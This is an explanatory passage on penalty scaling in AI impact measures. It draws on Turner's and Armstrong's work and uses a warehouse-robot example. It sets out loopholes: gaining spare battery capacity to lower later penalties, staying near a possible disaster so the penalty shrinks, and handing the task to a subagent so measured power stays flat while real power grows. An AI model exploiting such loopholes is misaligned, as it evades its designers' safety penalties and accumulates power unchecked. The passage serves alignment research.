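If we ignore discounting, the gain reduces the total penalty once the raw penalties of later actions add up to more than S + Δ. Suppose the warehouse robot starts each delivery with a no-op total of 920, takes the 100-watt-hour detour and then recharges. Acquiring a spare battery that holds 80 watt-hours adds 0.087 to the penalty once and lowers the penalty for each later delivery by 0.0087, so the reductions offset the initial increase after ten deliveries.

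When objectives are scaled separately, the agent can benefit from being able to do more damage. This happens if the divisor is an objective's range over the currently available actions, because a wider range shrinks the penalty for the same harm. When the robot can topple the whole glass stack, breaking a single crate adds only a tenth as much to the penalty as when it can't. The robot therefore has a reason to stay where a disaster is possible, even if it never causes one.

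These incentives matter most for an agent that plans by calculating the penalized reward directly. A sufficiently thorough optimizer would act on them, but an agent that learned from the reward might never discover them. Turner has since warned against assuming that a trained system pursues its reward as a goal, because reward signals work more like adjustments to what the system learns.

Turner's proposed remedy is the 2020 version for very capable agents, which uses the task reward as its only objective and divides by what the agent loses by doing nothing. With a separate auxiliary objective, an agent might find a way to become much better at its task without any of that gain showing up in the penalty. The new penalty is

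λ × max(V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, no-op))

where V is the best the agent could expect to achieve on its task from that point on. The penalty leaves out the reward that the agent earns immediately, so the agent can collect rewards without paying for them as long as it doesn't gain power.

The new divisor removes part of the incentive. If the immediate rewards are small, the top and bottom of the fraction are almost equal for the best available action, so that action's penalty is close to λ however large the divisor is. But an agent with a huge gain within reach, like a robot near the glass stack, still gets a smaller penalty for lesser gains. An action that achieves half the best possible gain has a penalty of about λ/2, but its penalty falls to about λ/100 if another option offers fifty times the previous best gain.

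Armstrong argues that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change the attainable values on which the whole formula depends. It could set up another system to pursue its task and let that system limit what the agent can do. The agent's measured power would then stay level while the other system's power grew. The numerator of the penalty would be zero, so no choice of divisor could restore the penalty.

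Turner basically agrees with the criticism. The problem has persisted through several redesigns, which Turner takes as some evidence, though not strong, that it is harder than the others. Turner thinks a better way of measuring inaction might solve it.

### Fixed divisors

A designer can remove the agent's incentive to change its divisor by fixing it in advance. If the designer always divides energy by 900 watt-hours, the robot doesn't get a smaller penalty by acquiring a larger battery or parking next to the glass. A fixed divisor doesn't answer Armstrong's criticism, since the agent could still manipulate its measured attainable values.

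Fixed divisors also go out of date. Suppose the robot's battery ages until it holds only 300 watt-hours. The detour now uses a third of the charge, but its penalty is still 0.111, as if it used a ninth. If the company instead installs a 9,000-watt-hour battery, the detour uses about 1 per cent of the charge, and the penalty is unchanged. A fixed divisor thus makes the robot too careless when its resources shrink and too cautious when they grow, as they do for an agent that is gaining power.

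One of Armstrong's readers raised a similar problem for moral theories. Suppose you fix total utilitarianism's scale before finding out how many lives the universe can support, when there is a 99 per cent chance that the number is 100 and a 1 per cent chance that it is a million. If the theory's range grows in proportion to the number of lives, its expected range is 10,099. Total utilitarianism then has 99 times the stakes of a theory whose range doesn't depend on the size of the universe if the number turns out to be a million, and about a hundredth of the stakes if it turns out to be 100. Either way, one theory decides almost everything. Armstrong suggested scaling separately for each possible size, but noticed that this would give total utilitarianism less weight per life in a large universe than in a small one.

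A designer could update the divisors on a schedule, using measurements from a separate reference agent, and have people approve each change. A new battery would then affect the scale only after someone had reviewed the change. But if the deployed agent can affect what the reference agent measures, it still has a reason to enlarge the divisors, even though it has to wait longer to benefit.
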